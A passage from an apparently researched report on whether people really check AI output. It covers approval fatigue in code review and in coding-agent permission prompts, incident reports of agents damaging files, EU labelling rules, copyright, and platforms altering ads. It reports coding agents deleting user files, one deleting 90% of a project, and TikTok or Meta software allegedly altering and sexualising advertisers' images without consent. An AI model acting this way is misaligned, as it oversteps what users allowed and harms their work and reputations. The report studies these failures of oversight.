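Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because comments declined as approvals rose, often among the same reviewers. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that if reviewers had only become more trusting, they would have approved more but inspected the code just as thoroughly.

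However, the increase in approvals would probably have reduced comments even if reviewers had inspected the code just as carefully, because they need to write fewer comments when they approve a change than when they ask for something. As an extreme case, suppose approvals contained no comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4. The increase in approvals would then lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, nearly the whole of the observed fall to 0.79. Some approvals contain comments, so the true effect is smaller, but it could still be large. The paper doesn't compare early approvals with late ones, which would help to separate this effect from that of less careful inspection.

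A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent may also reasonably spend less time on each change. Less effort is therefore compatible with the first explanation, as Yu and colleagues partly concede.

Another possible explanation for the difference between AI-written and human-written code is that teams increasingly gave easy jobs to agents and kept the hard ones for people. This would raise approvals for AI-written changes and lower them for human-written ones, even if reviewers behaved exactly as before. The median size of the AI-written changes stayed about the same, which is some evidence against this explanation, but size doesn't reliably indicate difficulty.

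Yu and colleagues attribute the rise in approvals to experience because approval was more closely related to the number of reviews a person had done than to the date. The two are hard to separate, since both increase together for any one reviewer. More importantly, the researchers had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't tell whether the additional approvals went to good or bad changes. The study is good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed, and habituation is a plausible reason, but the records don't show that reviewers caught a smaller share of the bad changes.

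### Approval fatigue in coding agents

Anthropic has published an experiment that measured a hit rate. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user before running commands or modifying files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users instead turn off every prompt.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they don't click "yes" to everything. But a user may reject a plan because she has a better idea, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start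 with the prompts switched off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know that the evaluation concerned this prompt. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the request. By comparison, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who knew they were judging requests, refused 45% of the unsafe ones shown in a plain prompt, although the tasks differed.

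Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is closer to direct evidence of habituation than anything in the pull-request records. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked quickly throughout, some of the decline would come from differences between testers rather than habituation.

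Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run the test, because it was replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in that experiment. Developers might be more careful with their own files than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose, but a hit rate of 13.6% is still low.

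### When an agent damages files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) Of these reports, 158 confirmed harm, such as an agent deleting a user's documents. The others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that could lead to harm.

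User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, so the agent didn't ask. In 31, the agent asked, but the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some cases belong to both groups. In one typical prompt, the agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but doesn't show what the code in the file will do.

Restrictive settings can also lead people to remove a protection altogether. One user of the coding program Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

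These reports show how approval can fail, but not how often. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many sessions ended without damage, and people rarely post about those. Eighty reports would be alarming if people had run 10,000 sessions with automatic approval, but much less so if they had run 100 million. The reports also can't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than asking the user first, because the number of sessions run each way is unknown. Cases where a user read a prompt and refused it are mostly missing too, because there is usually nothing to report.

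Public reports also leave out much of the damage that nobody notices. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users noticed the harm immediately, 83% of users did. The true share is probably lower, because people don't complain about file changes they don't know about.

### Twice the output, fewer human reviews

If reviewers were approving many more bad changes, the effects should eventually show up in the finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for these effects at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests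 each per month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of the pull requests as AI-written.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company covered most of the shortfall in reviewers with AI. The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

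People also wrote less in the reviews that remained. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. This fits the earlier argument that reviewing time is limited. When the work doubled, reviewers handled most of it with silent approvals, which take the least time.

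He and colleagues found no matching increase in reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers describe the share of pull requests that the company merged into its code as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%.

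A change is reverted only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is the best solution. A low revert rate can therefore hide undetected faults, faults that a developer repaired with a new change, and code that works but will be difficult to maintain. The rate may also be low because the AI label went to safer changes. He and colleagues conclude only that there is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they don't rule out slower or less visible harm.

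Even with those limits, the result is evidence against the idea that fewer human reviews quickly lead to disaster. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, the human reviews that disappeared may have seldom caught much, or the code may have improved enough to need less checking. Better code would make the rising approvals in Yu and colleagues' study more reasonable, although the two studies cover different projects.

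#### Do people check AI work less than human work?

Human review declined across the company's work generally, and reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-written changes for less attention. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written changes were about as likely as other changes to receive a human review. After the company set its target, they also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

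Studies of other projects also show mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human-written ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than human-written ones, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came largely from a few people who submitted many changes.

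Work that a person and an AI produce together may get the least outside attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it studied, 79.0% of merged changes of this kind had no comment or review from anyone except the contributor who submitted them. The contributor may have checked them carefully first, but the records can't show that. Similarly, if a trusted designer made a banner with an agent, everyone else in the studio could easily take her name on the file as proof that she inspected it.

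### Warning signs and possible responses

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists signs that a reviewer may be losing attention. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same. The reviewer may overrule the agent less often, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes are higher. Missing a planted error is more direct evidence of inattention.

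The pull-request studies show how easily a manager could misread the first of these signs. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied took longer to respond but wrote fewer comments. A dashboard that measured the time from submission to approval would have made them look more careful. A studio would need to record how long the reviewer had the picture open, and even that would include time when she wasn't looking at it.

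Yu and colleagues propose auditing long runs of approvals by having a second person inspect some of the work. How long a run should trigger an audit depends on how many defects there are. In the earlier banner example, the careful reviewer with the better generator approved 97.8% of the work. If her rejections fell at random, she would have about a one-in-three chance of approving any given fifty banners in a row. An audit triggered by fifty consecutive approvals would therefore often flag someone who was doing her job well. That's acceptable if the second check is quick and nobody treats it as an accusation.

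They also suggest rotation, so that no one person reviews too much of the agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, breaks and shifts. A fresh reviewer may be more alert, but she may also know less about the product. If the regular reviewer remembers which side the watch's crown is on and her replacement doesn't, rotation could lower the hit rate for misplaced crowns. Keeping the product photograph beside every banner would reduce this problem.

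Neither paper tested these proposals. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation, audits of long approval runs and dashboards on the basis of their findings. Mitchell and colleagues argue for better oversight and call for others to evaluate the measures. Planted errors have more support, from the laboratory experiments on rare targets.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to judge their performance. Reviewers who know that a manager is tracking a number may work towards it. For example, a designer whose manager wants more rejections can easily reject a few harmless banners.

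#### Asking less often

Another approach is to ask people to approve only an agent's consequential actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend requiring explicit verification before such actions and letting people review related changes as a batch. Researchers have tested parts of this approach.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. While the agent works, the system asks the user only about access to sensitive files. The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden damaging side effects, and the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. The system held the changes from the other three for the user to review at the end, but the test doesn't show whether a tired user would have spotted the damage. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the system, and needed fewer decisions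 from the user.

Anthropic's automatic mode also interrupts less, because the classifier lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The experiment with planted commands supports replacing routine prompts with the classifier, but it doesn't show that people judge the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. One customer it names is a team at Adobe, where an agent builds and verifies pricing and promotional web pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished pull requests.

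A creative platform could ask for approval less often by letting the agent make reversible edits on a copy and asking before it sends files to a client or publishes them. That seems sensible, provided the final request shows all the accumulated changes. If the agent makes twelve edits without asking and then shows only a "Publish" button, the final prompt is as uninformative as the ones it replaced.

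### From code to pictures

The workload problem probably applies to images in much the same way, because reviewers have limited time whatever the files contain. Approval fatigue should apply most directly to Premiere's strictest mode, which requires approval before every action.

Once an image is on the screen, its errors can be easier to spot than those in commands or code. A dangerous command can look routine, and a programmer may have to read code line by line to find a fault. A designer who glances at a banner will probably notice an extra strap in the picture, but is much less likely to notice a wrong digit in the price. Habituation to approval requests may therefore do less harm when defects are large and implausible than when they are small and plausible.

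Image work is at a serious disadvantage because it has no general equivalent of the automated tests programmers use to check whether code gives the expected result. Software can check an image's size or compare a logo with an approved file, but no general test can determine whether a picture still shows the product correctly. In the earlier experiments, most automatic quality measures failed to detect visible deterioration consistently. He and colleagues' company could move much of its reviewing to software and still see steady revert rates, but a studio shouldn't expect the same result from an AI reviewer that hasn't been tested on the studio's own products.

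Code reviewers also get an exact list of altered lines, but designers get no such list when a model has redrawn a flat picture.

Mistakes in pictures may also stay hidden longer than mistakes in code. Faulty code sometimes stops a product from working, which gives someone a strong reason to find the cause. An advertisement can show a watch with its crown on the wrong side for months without stopping anyone from buying the watch. The nearest equivalent of reverting code is replacing or withdrawing an advertisement, so a low replacement rate would be even weaker evidence of good work than a low revert rate.

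None of these records shows whether designers become less careful over time. The small creative studies found that people reject plenty of AI output while exploring ideas, and having to make judgments of taste may keep them looking closely. Checking the same accepted picture in thirty sizes is more like answering permission prompts, so habituation seems more likely there.

Adobe or another platform could study this with data from users who agreed to share it. The platform could record how long each AI edit was visible before the user accepted it and whether she opened the comparison with the original. An immediate undo would be weak evidence that she had missed something, because designers often undo an edit to try something else. A correction made days later, after she had accepted the edit and sent the file to a client, would be stronger evidence.

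## What creatives say and what written rules require

A large majority of creatives say that a person should make the final decision on AI-made work. Surveys can show how many people hold this view, but someone can sincerely hold it and still accept an edit without opening the file. Written rules are similarly limited, because they describe what a company or legislature wants reviewers to do, which may differ from what reviewers actually do.

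Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026) reports that 85% of creators say the final creative decision should always remain with the creator. Among creators who use creative AI or have tried it, 75% describe it as integrated or essential to how they work. Adobe doesn't state whether the 85% also covers only this group. Adobe and the polling company Harris surveyed more than 16,000 people in eight countries in May 2026.

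The survey counted people as creators if they publish digital content several times a month and earn money from it. It excluded people with full-time jobs in traditional creative roles, such as staff designers at advertising agencies. This affects what the 85% means, because many respondents probably make, approve and publish their own work, so their only alternative to making the final decision themselves is to leave it to the software. In an agency, the client usually makes that decision, and a designer who insisted on making it might lose the account.

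Adobe's announcement summarises the answers but omits the questionnaire, so it is unknown which options respondents had. It is easy to agree that creators should have the final decision when respondents give up nothing by agreeing. The result varied little between countries, at 87% in India, according to Adobe's *96 Percent of Indian Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026), and 90% in Australia, according to Adobe's *91 Percent of Australian Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026).

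Adobe sells the agents covered in the survey, and both headline results suit its marketing. In the same announcement, an Adobe vice president promises creators tools that keep creative decisions "firmly in their hands". This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a company with no product to sell might have asked how often creators publish something they haven't checked.

The survey also asked what would make respondents most comfortable giving an AI agent more independence. 44% wanted to be able to review, edit or undo its work at any point, 37% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, and 34% wanted limits on the data and tools it could use. The 44% is hard to interpret because Adobe doesn't say how many answers people could give. The option also combines an approval step with an undo button, so Premiere's undo history could satisfy these people even if the assistant never waited for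 their approval.

The survey also includes some reports of actual behaviour, such as the 57% who said their AI outputs typically need moderate or extensive editing before they are ready to share. These creators evidently look at the results and find things to change. They may mostly be adjusting the style, though, and a person can spend an hour on the colours without noticing that a label has changed.

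Only 49% of creators said they always or often disclose their use of AI, although 85% said audience expectations about disclosure were rising or holding steady. Some may feel no need to disclose it, since 75% believed their audience could already tell when AI had played a meaningful part. The experiments on reviewing suggest that this belief is too optimistic, since people who saw only the finished picture missed many AI edits.

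### How much time goes on checking?

In a survey by Adobe (2025), 85% of creators said they would use an AI agent that learns their creative style. Creators can want such an agent and still want the final decision, but the agent could make it harder for them to decide well. If it has learned a designer's palette and favourite crops, its pictures will look right to her at first glance, even when a detail such as a buckle is wrong.

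Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) describes AI taking a place in specific parts of creative jobs. It draws on answers from 1,433 creative professionals and creators, along with job advertisements, qualitative surveys and a study of 3,300 people training for creative work. In a separate survey of more than 800 US marketers and creatives in March 2026, Adobe found that the average creative spent 19 hours a week prompting and generating with AI. Some of that time must go to checking, because people usually look at one version before asking for another. But looking at a picture to decide what to ask for next is different from comparing it with the original before publication.

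*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, is more relevant to checking. They asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. This fits the earlier finding that experts are better at resisting bad advice. However, the participants worked in many occupations and described their own thinking, and Microsoft also sells AI tools.

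Surveys would be more useful if researchers asked about the last AI-edited piece each respondent published. General questions about control or confidence can't establish who signs off an advertisement or how long that person has to review it. Researchers could instead ask who opened the final file, whether that person had the original to compare it with, how many minutes the check took, and whether anything changed afterwards. People would still misremember or flatter themselves, but they would be describing a particular job.

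### Executives and their audience

A reviewer can inspect an advertisement carefully and still apply a standard that the audience doesn't share. In January, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB, 2026), a US trade association for digital advertising, reported that 82% of advertising executives believed Generation Z and Millennial consumers felt positive about AI-generated advertisements, while only 45% of those consumers did. The survey covered 505 US consumers aged 16 to 43 and 104 executives at companies that spend at least $1 million a year on media. According to MarketingProfs, both figures count answers of "very or somewhat positive".

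The IAB reports a gap of 37 percentage points between two different measures, the share of executives who believed that Generation Z and Millennial consumers felt positive about AI advertisements and the share of those consumers who did. Among Generation Z, 39% felt negative, compared with 20% of Millennials, so the combined negative share must lie between those figures, below the 45% who felt positive. An executive who thought that these consumers were positive on balance was arguably right.

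The IAB also reports that the gap has grown from 32 points in 2024. With only 75 executives in the earlier survey and 104 in the later one, a five-point change could easily be due to chance.

Other answers support the IAB's argument better because they show how consumers and executives describe the same thing. Among consumers, 20% called brands that use AI manipulative and 16% called them unethical, compared with 10% and 7% of executives. Executives more often associated AI with innovation (46%) and uniqueness (44%). An executive who sees an obviously generated forest as innovative has no reason to reject it, and zooming in won't show her that some viewers will dislike the advertisement for looking generated.

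The survey covered AI advertisements in general, so it can't predict how people will react to a particular one. It also can't show that executives approve advertisements their audience would reject. But it gives a studio a reason to show an advertisement to a few people outside the business before the client signs off.

### When a review counts under European law

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that give human review of AI output a direct legal effect. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Paragraph 4 requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, to label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest.

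The second duty has an exception. The article, as published by the European Commission, exempts a deployer from labelling such text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. These requirements resemble two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed, epistemic access and causal power.

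A spelling check doesn't qualify, and neither does an automated review or "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement". In one of the Commission's examples, a second AI system reviews and edits an article, then a human editor gives it a superficial grammar check. The publisher still has to label that article.

The exception no longer applies if an AI system substantively changes the text after the editor has signed it off. This addresses the problem that arose when an agent applied a client's comment to a finished advertisement. If the rule covers the text, someone would have to review the new wording before publication, or the publisher would have to label it.

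Most advertising copy falls outside the rule, but the Commission doesn't exclude claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. "Made for muddy mornings" would need no label, but a line about the smartwatch detecting an irregular heartbeat might need one because it makes a health claim. If the agent translated that line into five languages, the studio would be wise to have a competent speaker review each version. The Commission's examples of adequate review include a person checking the translation of an article.

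The guidelines don't set a minimum reading time or a share of errors that an editor must catch. An editor could examine a text deliberately, miss the error and still meet the standard, whereas the European Data Protection Supervisor's test depends on whether oversight improves outcomes. Proving that an editor examined the text deliberately is the harder problem, because a cursory review would leave the same approval log as a careful one.

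A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 gives companies one way to show that they comply. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to having appropriate policies for human review or editorial control before publication. Media companies may use their existing procedures. The European Commission warns that merely having an editorial policy doesn't satisfy the exception, though a policy is easy for a regulator to check. A publisher would have stronger evidence if its editors recorded which facts they checked and what they changed.

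The responsible party can be a company or an editorial board rather than the person who did the checking, but it must hold the ultimate legal responsibility, and the public should be able to find its name and contact details easily. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission also treats the advertising company as the deployer, even if an employee or a freelancer operated the AI system under its control. That gives individual designers some protection from the kind of blame Elish described, at least for the labelling duty, but an employer can still blame the designer afterwards.

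### Images get no exception for review

The exception for reviewed text doesn't extend to images, video or audio. If a picture is a deepfake, the deployer has to disclose that AI generated or altered it, even if people approved it. For evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, the deployer still has to disclose this but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Only some advertisements qualify for this flexibility, and purely commercial ones do not.

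The definition of a deepfake is wider than the popular one of a faked celebrity. It covers AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission counts consumer goods as objects and also includes things that could plausibly exist. Its examples suggest treating the smartwatch campaign as follows.

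| Picture in the advertisement | Deepfake label needed? |
|---|---|
| The real watch in front of a generated forest | No, if the picture doesn't mislead people about the watch |
| The same picture after colour correction or a background extension | Probably not |
| A generated watch that looks different from, or better than, the one on sale | Yes, if it can mislead people about the product |
| A realistic synthetic influencer demonstrating the watch | Yes, with the standard label |
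| A dragon flying past a castle | No, because the scene is plainly unreal |

The legal requirement in the third row can apply to changes nobody requested. Suppose the designer asks only for a new background, and the model also smooths the strap and moves the crown. If those changes could mislead buyers about the watch, the advertisement may need a label without anyone at the studio knowing it. The Commission says the test is objective and doesn't depend on intent to deceive.

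Article 50(4) doesn't require anyone to inspect an image, but a studio can't reliably tell whether the image needs a label without comparing it with the real product. A client who sees only the finished advertisement couldn't make that judgment. The file's metadata can't serve as the label, because viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools.

The company also has to judge the picture as its audience would. The Commission expects it to consider everyone who might foreseeably see the picture, including children and older people who may be easier to mislead. This calls for caution, because the IAB found that executives and the public view AI advertising differently.

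Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to add machine-readable marks to generated or altered content. The Commission's guidelines exempt minor edits, including filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio. That exemption is sensible when the extension only adds more background, such as moss. But when the software invents part of a product, the change can affect what viewers understand from the picture, and the guidelines treat changes of meaning as substantial. Someone has to look at the new area to tell which kind of change it is. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and courts could disagree with parts of it.

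The advertising industry's own rules also require advertisers to label some AI-made pictures, however carefully a designer has refined them. The disclosure framework from IAB (2026) calls for labels only where AI could mislead a reasonable consumer about authenticity, identity or representation. These cases include images and videos made from prompts, where people only refine, edit or composite the result. The IAB's accompanying announcement narrows this category to pictures that depict real-world events.

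### What copyright requires

Ninety per cent of the creators in Adobe's survey said it was important to be able to copyright work they make with AI. In the United States, copyright protection depends on creative contribution, so approving a picture isn't enough to qualify.

The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) that, with the tools then available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control over a picture to make her its author, even if she revises them many times. In 2023, the Office had already refused to register an image by Jason Allen, who reported using at least 624 prompts, because he wouldn't exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim. The Office also concluded in 2025 that a user doesn't become an author by choosing one output from several that she didn't control. A designer who looks at four generated forests and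 picks the second, for example, wouldn't become its author by picking it.

She can, however, own the creative work she adds. If she feeds her own drawing into the model and it remains visible in the result, her copyright covers that part. She can also claim creative changes she makes to a generated picture, and an original selection and arrangement of elements, even if AI made some of the elements. Masked edits are less certain. The Office accepted that tools for regenerating a chosen region can let a user control where individual elements go, but it decides case by case whether the result is creative enough.

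Around the same time, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image its maker built by repeatedly regenerating selected areas. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material, but not each generated piece on its own.

In the best-known court ruling since then, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture in his application, so the ruling doesn't establish how much a person has to contribute when working with an AI.

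Copyright is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone checked a picture. An art director could spend an hour comparing a generated watch advertisement with the actual watch and gain no copyright by doing so. A designer who paints an original border around the advertisement might own the copyright in the border without ever looking at the watch.

### A production company's permission

Netflix's August 2025 guidance for production partners, *Using Generative AI in Content Production*, requires productions to tell their Netflix contact about any planned use of generative AI. This may be enough if the use is low-risk, which means, among other conditions, that the output is temporary, doesn't copy protected material and doesn't replace a performer's work without consent, and that the tool doesn't train on the production's material.

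A production needs written approval to use AI-generated material in the final work, or for any use of AI that involves a performer's likeness, personal data or someone else's intellectual property. Some cases call for judgment. A generated poster in the background of a shot may be low risk if nobody is meant to notice it, but the production should consult Netflix if the poster matters to the story.

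The person at Netflix approves a proposed use, often before the images exist, much as a user approves an agent's plan in Adobe's Plan Mode. That person doesn't have to contribute creatively or inspect each finished frame. Netflix can refuse or ask for changes before the production has spent much money, so the approval does more than name a responsible person. This is a good time to stop a production from imitating an actor who hasn't agreed. If the approved poster later appears on screen with a misspelled name, someone watching the footage will have to catch it.

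## Case reports: changes missed, never shown, or approved and rejected by the public

In January 2024, nobody at Nine News caught a change to a politician's clothes before the picture went on air. In 2026, several advertisers learned from the public that Meta or TikTok had apparently altered their advertisements, and they said they had no chance to check the new versions. In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made advertisement that people had deliberately approved.

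Nearly all the evidence comes from news reports, many of them based on one side's account. The platforms hold records that could confirm or refute most of the claims, but they have said little publicly about individual cases.

### A politician's dress

Nine News's graphics department resized an online photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of parliament in the Australian state of Victoria, for a television story about duck hunting. Purcell wore a dress in the original, but the broadcast version showed her in a top that left her midriff bare. She posted the two pictures together and wrote that Nine had also enlarged her breasts.

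Nine apologised. According to The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine's photo-editing excuse*, the network said no staff member was behind the alteration, and its news director, Hugh Nailon, blamed "the automation by Photoshop". Adobe replied the same day that any changes "would have required human intervention and approval". B&T's *Any Changes Would Have Required Human Intervention* (2024) took Adobe's reply to mean that Nine's staff were at fault, and reported that Nine had issued no further statement.

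The two companies' statements can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Thomson (2024), in *Nine was slammed for 'AI editing' a Victorian MP's dress*, explains that Photoshop had recently gained a tool that extends a picture beyond its edges without a written prompt. Someone at Nine could therefore have used the tool and kept the result, which would fit Adobe's statement, without asking for a bare midriff. The "approval" would then have consisted of keeping the picture. Adobe's statement doesn't establish whether anyone at Nine compared the result with the original.

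Cam Wilson, a journalist at the Australian news site Crikey, tried to reproduce the alteration. TV Tonight's *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all?* reports that he took head-and-torso pictures of three female and three male politicians and had Photoshop extend them downwards. The software gave all three women more revealing clothes in at least some of the results. It never did this to the three men, who stayed in suits. From what appeared to be the same cropped picture of Purcell that Nine had used, Photoshop produced bikini briefs or very short shorts. Only one picture of a woman, showing the state premier Jacinta Allan in a blouse, came back with trousers.

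This is good evidence that Photoshop could sexualise a woman's picture without being instructed to. It is weaker evidence about what happened at Nine, because Wilson got a different outfit from the one on television and TV Tonight doesn't report how many times he tried each picture. Unlike a blouse, a suit jacket is also a strong clue to what the software should draw below it. That might explain some of the difference between the men's and women's pictures, but it hardly explains why the software drew briefs.

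What Photoshop adds depends heavily on how the source picture is cropped. Thomson shows that when the photograph stops around Purcell's hips, Photoshop continues the dress. With a tighter crop, it has to invent more of her body and clothing. The allegation about her breasts also depends on the crop. The extension tool by itself leaves the existing part of a photograph alone, so it shouldn't have changed her chest if Nine's source picture already included it. A reader of TV Tonight made this objection, and the site replied with a link to a picture that it said Nine had used, adding that AI had filled in "midriff and more". Nine could settle the question by publishing the working file.

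Whoever resized the picture was best placed to stop the mistake, because the department had found the original and could have compared it with the new version. A producer who saw only the finished graphic would have found the change harder to notice. A woman in a short top looks plausible, and in the experiments on reviewing, people often missed plausible alterations when they had no original to look at.

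Nailon called resizing "common practice", which may help explain the failure. Scaling or cropping a photograph doesn't change what someone is wearing, so an experienced graphics artist had little reason to check the clothing. No report establishes whether the artist looked at the new picture and missed the change or sent the picture on without looking, so it is unclear whether this was rubber-stamping.

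A general rule might not have helped. Thomson cites the Australian journalists' code of ethics, which asks them to present "true and accurate" pictures and disclose misleading manipulation. He also interviewed photo editors and others in related jobs, and found that some news organisations ban AI-generated content or allow it only in illustrations that nobody would mistake for photographs. Either ban would have covered the extended picture of Purcell only if the artist had thought of resizing it as generating content.

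### Finji and TikTok

Finji, a small American publisher of the video games *Tunic* and *Night in the Woods*, says it had no way to see or edit the AI versions of its TikTok advertisements. Nine, by contrast, had the altered picture on its own computers. The games site IGN investigated Finji's case in February 2026, and a forum has copied its full article as Sameteem's *Tunic, Night in the Woods Publisher Says TikTok Is Creating and Running*.

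Finji was advertising several of its games on TikTok, including the then-unreleased *Usual June*. The company's chief executive, Rebekah Saltsman, told IGN that it had AI "turned all the way off" on the platform. When people began to complain in the comments under its ordinary advertisements, Finji asked its followers for screenshots. These showed slideshows in place of the videos Finji had uploaded. The slideshows appeared to come from Finji's official account.

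Most of the pictures looked much like the originals, but one showed the heroine of *Usual June* alone and down to her ankles, with a bikini bottom, enormous hips and thighs, and boots above the knee. PC Gamer's *Indie publisher alleges TikTok is AI-generating offensive ads using its characters* (2026) notes that the character is a Black woman, and Finji called the picture racist and sexualised. TikTok hasn't explained how the picture was made. Judging from the description, software may have extended artwork that stopped higher up, in which case it had to generate the lower half of a woman's body, as Photoshop did in Wilson's test.

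TikTok's support staff changed their account several times.

| Date in February 2026 | What TikTok support told Finji |
|---|---|
| 3rd | Two AI features, Smart Creative and Automate Creative, were off, and the advertisements should contain nothing made by AI |
| 6th | There was no sign of AI-generated material or slideshows |
| 6th, after Finji sent the screenshot again | Support was "no longer disputing whether this occurred" and would try to connect Finji with a senior representative |
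| 10th | The campaign had included a "catalog ads format" that mixes slideshows with videos, as part of a scheme to improve advertisers' results |
| Later | The escalation team had given its final findings, and no senior representative would get in touch |

After another complaint, support promised to escalate the matter again. Finji followed up on 17 February but had received no answer when IGN published its article. TikTok declined to comment to IGN on the record.

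IGN saw the support conversation, pictures of Finji's settings and viewers' screenshots. The evidence that the two features were off is fairly strong, because TikTok's agent confirmed it. The evidence that TikTok's software drew the offensive picture is less direct. It consists of viewers' screenshots, comments under the advertisements, and a support agent who accepted Finji's evidence without saying that TikTok had found the picture in its system. Saltsman also suspected that a second character had received similar treatment, but she knew of it only from comments.

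The explanation of 10 February accounts for the slideshows but not for the bikini, since software that only arranges existing pictures wouldn't draw a new one. According to the message, "AI-generated or automatically created content" had appeared in the advertisements, but "automatically created content" could mean an ordinary slideshow.

Engadget's *Tunic publisher claims TikTok ran 'racist, sexist' AI ads* and Kotaku also covered the dispute. Both rely on IGN, so neither provides independent confirmation.

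TikTok could have prevented this by showing Finji the new version and waiting for an answer. Finji apparently couldn't have prevented it by being more careful, since it had already turned off the features it knew about. TikTok support offered to let Finji request a place on an "opt-out blocklist", but didn't guarantee approval. TikTok could therefore refuse the opt-out and keep control over pictures that Finji had no right to approve.

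### Thinner models and a second pair of handlebars

Snag, a British tights company, makes a similar complaint about Meta. Its advertisements normally show models of many sizes, and it says it never uses generative AI. Parisi (2026), in *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers*, reports that customers began asking about odd, artificial-looking advertisements with thinner models. Snag's founder, Brie Read, said Meta had made the advertisements from the company's existing pictures.

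Read showed Parisi screenshots of some of the advertisements, including one of a woman with three legs. According to Parisi's article, the software also turned larger models into thinner ones and replaced Black models with white women. Read said that Meta was altering 5% of a company's advertisements, even though Snag had opted out of every AI feature it could find.

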